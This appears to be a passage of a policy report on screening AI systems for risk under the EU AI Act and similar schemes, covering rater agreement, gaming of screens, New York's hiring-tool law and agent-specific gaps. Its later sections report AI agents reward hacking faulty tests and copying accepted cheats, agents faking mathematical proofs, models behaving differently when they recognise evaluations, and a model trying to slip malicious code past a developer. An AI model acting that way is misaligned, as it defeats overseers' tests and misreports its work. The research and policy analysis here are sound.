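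A clearer set of questions might reduce such differences. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* with 16 people who work on AI, nine of them without a legal background. Each person classified four systems using a draft of the Act, then four others using a decision tree. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft mentions, and half were hard.

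| | Without the tree | With the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 66% | 72% |
| Alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Alpha, non-lawyers, obvious cases | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Alpha, non-lawyers, hard cases | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The gain in accuracy is tiny. On obvious cases, people gave 21 correct answers out of 32 without the tree and 23 out of 32 with it. Everyone used the tree second, so practice could explain the difference.

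The tree seems to have helped non-lawyers agree on the obvious cases, but on the hard ones their agreement was no better than chance. Krippendorff considers an alpha above 0.8 satisfactory and one between 0.67 and 0.8 enough only for tentative conclusions. Every figure in the table is well below 0.67.

The tree's first question is whether a system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. This is as vague as the law, so the tree can't produce agreement. People disagreed about what the question meant even in one of the obvious cases, software that recognises patients' emotions. Nearly half thought the software would help patients without seriously affecting their rights, and chose the tier with only transparency duties. The others saw a possible violation and chose high-risk.

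### Language models as assessors

Language models are much cheaper than compliance experts and can classify thousands of systems. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) provides 339 scenarios for testing them and reports results for Mistral Small 3.2, a small model that could look up the Act's articles. In the results below, recall (or sensitivity) is the share of a tier's scenarios that the model correctly assigned to that tier. Precision is the share of the model's answers for that tier that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

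| Tier | Scenarios | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited (mainly transparency duties) | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The model correctly labelled only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios, and about half of the scenarios it labelled "limited" belonged in another tier. Confusing the minimal and limited tiers does little harm in alignment screening, because neither leads to a full examination. The model also put roughly 10 of the 86 high-risk scenarios in the wrong tier, and those errors matter more, unless it labelled the scenarios "prohibited".

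However, the answer key is weak. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and the tier it was told to write each one for counts as the correct answer. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether two models apply the tiers in the same way. It also bases the limited tier partly on Article 10, which in the Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Davvetas and colleagues present their test as a demonstration, and it gives little evidence of what the leading models can do today.

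appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from 2026, used real products. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, voted on the tier of products from 628 German start-ups, and two people reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups, often because the tier depended on how customers would use the product. For the other 559, the vote matched the final tier 89.6% of the time.

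Most of the errors were false alarms. The vote flagged all 142 start-ups that ended up in the high-risk tier, and 55 that did not. That is a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87%, which would be excellent for a first screen. The real sensitivity is probably lower, because the reviewers saw the models' answer and changed it only if they thought it was wrong. If the models called a high-risk product low-risk and the reviewers accepted that, the study counted the answer as correct. The study does not report how often the two reviewers agreed.

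### Agreeing and being wrong

If Ana and Ben put a system in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on the wrong tier. For example, they might both classify the CV-ranking tool from its terms of service, which state that it only prepares files for a recruiter, and both wrongly accept the exemption for preparatory tasks.

People with the same training are especially likely to make the same mistake. For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements by type. They agreed most on documentation duties, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, and least on requirements that took more expert judgement. The paper cautions that agreement among raters with a shared professional profile shows consistency but doesn't establish that their interpretation is valid. The same caution applies to agreement among language models trained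 on much the same text.

Checking validity requires an answer that doesn't come from the assessors. For borderline cases under the AI Act, there may be none until a court rules. Questions about affordances are easier to check, because somebody can log in with the booking agent's account and try to open the payroll files.

### Do people agree about what an agent can do?

None of these studies measures whether people agree on questions about agency, such as whether a system can act outside its design frame or acquire resources. Liu and colleagues' questionnaire scores agents on similar questions, but they report no test of agreement.

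People can apply a scale of autonomy consistently to written answers. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers sorted software developers' answers into five autonomy levels and agreed closely (kappa = 0.94). But the answers described how much autonomy the developers would accept from AI, and judging how much autonomy a particular agent has is probably harder.

The closest evidence comes from language models acting as raters. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had panels of three models rate the controls built into 30 public agents, such as limits on how long a run can last and approval for consequential actions. Fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. When a second panel rated the same files, 27 of the 30 levels matched, with a kappa of 0.79. When the selection of files changed as well, only 11 of 22 levels matched, and kappa fell to 0.09, about what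 chance would produce.

The levels changed mainly because panels left a control unrated if they hadn't seen the relevant file, and one unrated control could decide the level. Ratings changed little for the controls that both panels rated. The judges mostly agreed on which agents ran code without isolation, but not on which ones failed to report their own errors.

All the judges were models from a single family, so these figures can't show how well human assessors would agree. People also work from different information. The hotel chain's IT staff can see what the booking agent's account can access, while the supplier knows which tools the agent has, so they could disagree about the agent even if they interpreted every question the same way.

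### A study that would settle it

Researchers could choose 120 agents from several organisations so that roughly half should get a "yes" on each of the three screening questions. They would make test copies of 40 of these agents and plant a fault in each, such as a manager's borrowed account, a supplier's offer of credit, or a performance score that rises when the agent gives customers false confirmations.

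The assessors should be the people who would normally fill in the form, including product owners, security staff and compliance officers. They would answer the three questions for each agent, choose an autonomy level, and assign an AI Act tier for comparison. They would not see a model's suggestion or a colleague's answers. They also would not rate their own systems, which removes one motive for misclassifying a system on purpose.

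Four people would assess each agent from the same set of documents, and four others would assess it by inspecting the running system. At one hour per assessment, that takes 960 hours. A separate team would spend a day testing what each agent can reach and spend, which adds about another 960 hours. The total is less than a third of the 6,900 hours that the organisation in the first worked example spends on one round of screening and reviews.

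The researchers would calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each question and check the answers against the test results and the planted faults. The planted faults matter most for the question about unintended ways of pursuing a goal, because a day of testing can't establish that the answer is "no". The sample can't be much smaller, because with two assessors and 100 systems, the 95% interval around Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.38 is already wide, from about 0.13 to 0.62.

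If assessors disagreed when they read the same documents, the questions would need better wording. If they agreed when reading documents but not when examining running systems, the form would have to specify which evidence to collect. If they agreed but still missed the planted faults, adding more assessors with the same training wouldn't help much. Assessors would probably agree most on the question about resources, since a spending limit is easy to check, and least on the one about unintended behaviour.

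## How can a screen be gamed?

The person filling in the form can get a system into a lower tier without telling an outright lie, by settling every doubtful point in its favour. They have an incentive to do this because they usually work for the organisation that would pay for a full review, and often for the team that wants to launch the system. Even so, assessors who put the same system in different tiers may all be honest.

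### When misreporting pays

A company that cares only about money will misreport if

cost avoided > chance of detection × penalty,

where the penalty is everything that getting caught would cost. Suppose an honest answer would cost a company €200,000 in testing, paperwork and delay, and the fine for a false one is €15 million. Misreporting pays if the chance of detection is below 200,000 / 15,000,000, or about 1.3%. A regulator that catches one false answer in 50 would deter this company, but one that catches one in 100 would not.

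But a regulator may impose much less than the maximum fine. If getting caught costs the company only €300,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 67%. Many companies would answer honestly anyway, out of principle or fear of bad publicity, but a screen also has to work on companies that wouldn't.

Inside a company, a wrong answer may not lead to a fine. A product manager at the hotel chain who answers "no" to all three screening questions saves the team a 100-hour review and perhaps several weeks' delay. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the manager may face nothing worse than an awkward meeting.

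An organisation under review may also control what outsiders learn about it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their METR review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's own report. And when a company can veto a review, the public can't know whether it has blocked a harsher one.

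### Five ways into a lower tier

| Method | Example | Record that could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the purpose narrowly | A CV-ranking tool that "only prepares" files | Sales material, and which CVs recruiters opened |
| Keeping a nominal human in the loop | One employee approves an agent's 400 payments a day | Time spent on each approval, and the number of rejections |
| Splitting a system into parts | Five agents that can each spend $2,000, in place of one that can spend $10,000 | The combined limit, and the data the agents share |
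| Staying just under a number | A team revises its answers until the score falls from 26% to 25% | Earlier drafts of the form |
| Not answering | An employer never mentions its hiring tool | The vendor's invoices |

The European Commission's draft guidelines are meant to block the first three by considering all of a provider's materials together, not counting human involvement in a system's favor, and treating connected parts as one system.

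It is harder to prove that a team deliberately stayed just under a questionnaire or compute threshold, because some systems fall there without any gaming. A cluster of systems just under the threshold is more suspicious. Suppose a government publishes 200 questionnaire scores, and the tier changes above 25%. If 30 scores are between 23% and 25% but only five are between 26% and 28%, the most likely explanation is that teams adjusted their answers.

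The five methods count as gaming when they lower a system's tier without reducing its risk. But if the hotel chain removes its booking agent's access to payroll to avoid a review, the screen has worked, because the agent can now do less harm.

### New York's hiring law

The best-documented case is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, which covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by race and sex, post the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. These duties apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer does one of three things:

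- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's decision

Two employers could rent the same hiring tool, and only one would need an audit. The other could say that its recruiters give interviews more weight than the tool's score, and applicants could not check whether this was true.

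In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the required bias audits and notices to applicants as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided its tool is out of scope, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit it has chosen not to post, or has posted where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a violation rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the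 law covers.

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers also stopped using them, so some of the employers that stayed silent really had nothing to disclose.

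Some employers also appear to have hidden bad results. An audit reports impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios, though they don't know why.

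The law's penalties help to explain this. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a terrible result and still comply, but that result could become evidence in a discrimination case. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Suppose posting an unfavourable audit costs an employer $100,000 on average, including the legal risk (an invented figure). Even at the maximum fine, posting is cheaper only if the chance of being caught for not posting exceeds about 18%.

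An employer can also influence what an audit finds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also let an audit omit some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the omission.

### What the city's enforcers found

The actual chance of detection was probably far below 18%. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. If all 17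 were real, the city caught about 6% of them.

Even that figure makes the city look better than it should, because these were the easy cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Employers that had published none were therefore left out of the sample. According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

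The department relied mostly on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. Those who tried might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department answered that it had no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak because silence under this law can be consistent with either compliance or violation, so one would expect little evidence even if violations were widespread. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative,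 but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found it may do so and rarely does.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that its priorities include decisions made by algorithms. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The larger staff will make much more difference if the department also looks for employers that have posted nothing.

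### Governments that screen themselves

Public bodies, like companies, have to pay for their own reviews, which can give them a reason to understate risk. In *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that Dutch government organisations had an incentive to classify their AI systems as low-risk. The 70 organisations covered by the report said they were using or had used 433 AI systems. For more than half of these systems, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

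The organisations had entered only 5% of the systems in the government's public register of algorithms. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) says the government created this register after a childcare benefits scandal in which algorithms were central to singling out supposed fraudsters and thousands of people were falsely accused.

The register covered only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22. Some of that gap is less worrying than it looks, because 167 of the systems were experiments and only 120 were in regular use. But even if all 22 registered systems were in regular use, the register would have covered only 18% of the systems in that group.

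In November 2024, the responsible state secretary answered parliament's questions about the audit (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). A Dutch agency that puts a system in too low a tier avoids work, and it faces no fine yet under the AI Act's high-risk rules because they have been delayed.

New York City has a similar weakness, since a state audit found that it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That may mean that agencies have become more open or that they use more AI, and only a check for unreported tools could distinguish the two.

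### Models that recognise tests

A screen that relies on behaviour tests can produce a false answer even when everyone at the company is honest, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, since training may simply have led the model to behave better in situations that resemble tests.

Models now very commonly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and neither necessarily changes what the model does. Anthropic's own figure for the model is closer to a measure of effect. In 43% of audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity could connect test awareness to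 a choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The worst case is a model that always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it misbehaves in none of 100 test runs, a tester would normally conclude that its true failure rate is below about 4%, using the same 95% interval as before. But if the model suspected a test in 96 of those runs, only the other four are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and four clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 49%. At that rate, the tester would need 500 runs to get 20 informative ones, and may not know which ones they are, because a model may not mention its suspicions.

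Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's investigation of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer. In recreations of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

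Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice for a screen because a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to dismiss bad results on the grounds that the model "knew it was a test", while accepting good results from the same test. It is safer to require a full review after a bad result and not to let a good result excuse the system from one.

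A full review has the same problem, though less severely, because reviewers can also study the model's internal workings and its behavior in real use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests, but AISI warns that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

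### Registers, random audits, fines and records

A public register works best against employers that disclose nothing. New York has no central collection of bias audits, so anyone looking for one has to search each employer's website. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository. They would also extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would cover some tools that recruiters ignore, but employers would lose their easiest excuse for not complying, which is that they don't rely much on the result.

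The city could go further and require every employer with such a tool to register it, and any employer that claims an exemption to give a reason that an inspector can check. The EU already requires this of some providers through its register of exempted systems. But the Dutch case shows that a register can stay nearly empty, so somebody has to look for missing entries, for example by comparing the register with an agency's software purchases.

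Random audits raise the chance of detection directly. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 5,000 systems, and an audit exposes a false answer half the time. To raise the chance of detection above the 1.3% in the first example, the regulator has to audit about 2.7% of the systems each year, or roughly 135, which is affordable. But if getting caught costs only €300,000, even auditing all 5,000 would not be enough, because the chance of detection would be 50% and it has to exceed 67% to deter the company. Random audits and serious penalties therefore depend on each other. The sample also has to include organisations that filed nothing, unlike the city's sample of 32 companies.

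Honest people often disagree about the right tier, so a large fine for any wrong answer would punish some who did their best and push others to send harmless systems to full review. Fines can also encourage companies to stay ignorant. Wright and colleagues describe how organisations avoid collecting information that might expose them to legal claims. A better rule would set little or no penalty for a company that disclosed the facts but misjudged the tier, and a high penalty for one that hid the facts or never looked for them. Employers in New York might also post unfavourable audits more often if the law gave them some protection from lawsuits while they fixed the tool.

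Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution studies that found false data from both outside auditors and the companies themselves. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on every registered system. If the fee were the same in every tier, a false answer would no longer save a company the cost of the audit, though it could still help the company avoid the delay.

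The easiest countermeasure is to ask questions that can be answered from records. People can be too hopeful when they answer "Does a person make the final decision?", so a better question is "How many of the agent's last 1,000 recommendations did staff reject, and how long did they spend on each?" If staff rejected two and spent four seconds on each recommendation, human review is nominal. People can game this question too, by waiting a minute before they click or rejecting a few recommendations at random. But they would have to do this every day, and falsifying a log is much harder to explain as an honest difference of opinion than an overly hopeful answer.

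Records are also the best protection against a model that recognises tests. The booking agent's login permissions and the purchasing agent's card limit stay the same whether or not the model detects a test, and staff can check both without running the model.

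## What do existing schemes miss when the system is an agent?

Suppose the hotel chain runs three systems on the same rented model, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

- A **CV-ranking tool** reads job applications and gives recruiters a ranked list. It can do nothing else, and a recruiter regularly compares its rankings with a sample of the CVs.
- A **refund agent** handles guests' complaints and can return up to $200 to the card that paid for the booking. Its account allows nothing else, and the payment company blocks its refunds above $5,000 a day. The chain judges it by how many complaints it closes without help from staff.
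- A **coding agent** maintains the booking software. It writes changes, tests them and installs them itself, using credentials for the live servers and the guest database. The chain judges it by how many bug reports it closes, and nobody reads every change.

| | CV-ranking tool | Refund agent | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Transparency duties | Transparency duties at most |
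| Canada's questionnaire | Probably level II | Probably level I or II | Not covered |
| Singapore's five impact factors | 2 apply | 4 apply | 5 apply |
| EU compute threshold | Model is above it | Model is above it | Model is above it |
| Can it act outside its design frame? | No | No | Yes |
| Could it pursue its goal in unintended ways? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it acquire resources? | No | No | Yes |

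The EU results follow *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which matches nine common types of agent to the laws that apply to them. The Canadian results are estimates that assume a federal department runs similar systems. Singapore's framework offers factors to weigh but no tiers, so its row shows only the number of factors.

The compute threshold applies to the model, so the result is the same for all three systems. The model's developer has duties, but the threshold doesn't help the chain decide which of its systems to examine first.

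The EU and Canadian schemes focus mainly on decisions about people, so the CV-ranking tool ranks highest under both. It passes the screening questions because it can only produce a list, but that list could still be unfair to hundreds of applicants. Questions about agency therefore can't replace sorting systems by use.

The refund agent gets its one "yes" because generous refunds are an easy way to close complaints. The payment company's limit caps the loss at $5,000 a day. If nobody noticed for nine days, the loss could reach $45,000, just above screening's break-even point in the first worked example.

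### Why the coding agent can escape the high-risk tier

The coding agent gets a "yes" on every screening question, yet the EU's strictest duties for AI systems don't apply to it because Annex III doesn't list software maintenance. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out that a more powerful model wouldn't change this. The duties would apply only if the agent were used for something else, such as keeping a power grid safe.

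This has odd effects. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. But the standard supports a requirement that applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider of an ordinary coding agent doesn't have to follow it. Similarly, if the chain asks its coding agent to rewrite the formula in the CV-ranking tool, the tool might need a new legal assessment, but the agent would not.

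Other EU laws cover part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software sold with a network connection, though an agent offered purely as an online service may fall outside it. The Act also concerns protection against attackers, whereas the chain mainly concerns what the agent might do in normal operation. Liability law can help only after harm has occurred, and Nannini and colleagues find that no EU law requires providers of such agents to show in advance that normal operation won't harm people.

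One can defend the result because a week of lost bookings is mostly a commercial loss, which the high-risk tier isn't meant to prevent and the chain has good reason to avoid. This defence is weaker when an agent's credentials give it access to other people's data, and weaker still when it can reach other organisations' systems, as the agents did in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

### Does the Act fit agents?

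Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that people with well-defined roles can divide the responsibility. None of these assumptions fits the coding agent well. What it can do depends on the credentials the chain gives it, and a new tool can quickly change its risk. The companies that make its tools often have no role under the Act.

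Companies in the chain make many of the most important choices, such as which tools and permissions the agent gets. But the Act requires little of deployers, even for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider must design ways for people to oversee the system, while the deployer has no clear duty to implement complex oversight measures.

Nannini and colleagues have more confidence in the existing framework. They think an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which is deliberately technology-neutral. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* reports that the European Commission also considers the existing definitions sufficient. Nannini and colleagues see the provider's main task as listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect.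 Each item may make another law apply. For example, an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies has to comply with rules on confidential communications as well as data protection law.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to most agents but argue that it fits them poorly. Nannini and colleagues concede that EU product law was designed for separate, identifiable updates and doesn't suit a system that adapts continuously. They differ mainly on how far careful documentation can make up for the poor fit.

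For screening, the coding agent example supports Gardhouse and colleagues' position. A complete inventory would record that the agent can delete the guest database, but that wouldn't make the agent high-risk. The inventory is still worth making because it is nearly the same list of tools, accounts and connections that an operator needs to answer the first screening question, so the legal team and the person screening the agent can share the work.

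### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most schemes examine one system at a time, but some failures arise only when systems interact. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned.

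*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

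When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After the first round, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked as "accepted" any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

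Some of that gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which makes cheats more common both in the record and among the agents that read it. Vaid avoided this confound in experiments that controlled the contents of the record. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

The 44% starting point probably reflects one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. An operator could easily write a sentence like that without meaning to encourage cheating.

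In another experiment, catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

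Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These effects are strong, but the setting was unusual. Every task was a programming problem that nobody could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

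Cheating has also spread among agents without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

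A form filled in for one agent would badly understate this risk. If each of ten coding agents has a 7% chance of cheating on a task, independently of the others, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. If the others can then see the accepted cheat, most of them may copy it. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system only if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and repairing booking software isn't one. Screening would be safer if it treated agents that can read one another's accepted work as one system. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would stop many cheats from being marked as accepted and then copied.

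### Changes after launch

An agent can change a great deal after screening, even without a new product launch. Its operator may add a tool or switch on its memory, and its supplier may replace the model. Its behaviour may also drift, changing gradually without any update.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act deals with such changes through the concept of substantial modification. A change after launch counts if it meets both of these conditions:

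1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

A substantial modification can require a new assessment, and anyone else who makes one may become the system's provider.

Suppose a recruitment agent ranks applicants and remembers how recruiters respond. If it chooses among tools that its provider listed and tested, its legal status doesn't change. If it retrains itself on recruiters' decisions in a way the provider didn't plan for, that may be a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues consider gradual drift in behavior the hardest case. Over a year, the agent's stored notes might lead it to rank people with career breaks lower because recruiters tended to skip them. Nobody changed the software, so there is no obvious time to check whether the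 law requires a new assessment.

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents cannot comply with the Act if nobody can trace their drift. They reason that a provider must show that a high-risk system still behaves within the limits the provider assessed, so it needs to be able to notice when the system leaves them. That requires records of the tools, memory and rules the agent had at each point. Without those records, the provider can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, so it can't show that it meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

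When an agent handles few cases, ordinary variation can hide a large change in its decisions. Suppose the recruitment agent used to shortlist 30% of applicants with career breaks and now shortlists 25%. If 1,000 of them apply each month, chance moves the monthly figure by about 3 percentage points either way, so the 5-point drop is noticeable. If only 50 apply, chance moves it by about 13 points, and detecting the drop would take roughly seven months of applications.

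The conclusion seems right, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues describe what would make drift traceable:

- regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules
- continuous comparison of its behaviour with the original assessment
- a limit beyond which the provider reassesses it
- a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial

A provider can also prevent some drift by clearing the agent's memory, and Vaid's experiments offer a little support for this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, and 32% for agents that started with an empty record.

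Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that their conclusion described the law as it already stood. Since the July amendment, that conclusion applies from December 2027 at the earliest, and even then it won't cover the coding agent's drift.

### When to screen again

An operator can repeat its screening questions without waiting for a legal definition. AAIF advises teams to review an agent's legal classification whenever its purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. In its example, someone connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. That change could take only a few minutes and turn an agent subject to few legal duties into a high-risk one.

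A screen for alignment needs a longer list.

| Event | What to ask again |
| --- | --- |
| New tool, connection or account right | Can it act outside its design frame, or acquire resources? |
| New model version, from the operator or a supplier | Could it pursue its goal in unintended ways? Has it become able to get around its limits? |
| Memory switched on, or storage shared with other agents | Can it act outside its design frame? |
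| New measure of success, or fewer checks by people | Could it pursue its goal in unintended ways? |
| Higher spending limit or computing quota | Can it acquire resources, and how much could it lose? |
| Connection to another agent | All three questions, for the agents together |
| New purpose or new group of people affected | All three questions, and the legal tier |
| Incident, or a monitored figure outside its usual range | All three questions |
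| A year without any of these events | All three questions, because drift may not produce an event |

If 500 systems each had four such events a year, repeating a one-hour screen every time would take 2,000 hours a year. Asking only about what changed might take ten minutes per event, or about 333 hours a year. Finding out that an event has happened is harder, especially when a supplier replaces the model.

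### If nearly every system is an agent

The screening questions therefore look more useful than legal tiers for agents, but they may flag too many systems to show which need more scrutiny. They cover tools, open-ended goals and resources, which are much of what makes an agent useful. If most new systems are agents, the questions may flag nearly all of them.

Suppose 400 of the organisation's 500 systems are now agents, and the questions flag 90% of the agents and 10% of the rest, or 370 systems in total. At 100 hours per review, plus 500 hours for the screen, the work takes 37,500 hours, compared with 50,000 for reviewing everything. An organisation that didn't have enough staff time to review everything probably doesn't have enough for three-quarters of that work.

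The organisation could grade the answers, then give full reviews to the 70 flagged systems with the highest grades and a ten-hour check to the other 300. This would take 10,500 hours, including the screen. Suppose all 20 bad systems are among the 370 flagged, and the short check finds half of the bad systems it examines. If the top 70 include 12 of the bad systems, the organisation finds 16 in all. If the grades are no better than chance, the top 70 will include about 4 and the organisation will find about 12. Grading saves the same amount of work in both cases, so the saving isn't evidence that the grades identify the bad systems.

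A level of autonomy would be a poor basis for the grades. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that agents differ in kind from ordinary models because they run in a loop, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again, with tools that affect other systems. If regulators reserve the term "agentic" for the top two of five levels, they create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which already have the loop and the tools. This is a good objection to a cut-off based on autonomy. It is less convincing against grading in general, because the paper locates the risk in things such as permissions and sandboxing, which come in degrees.

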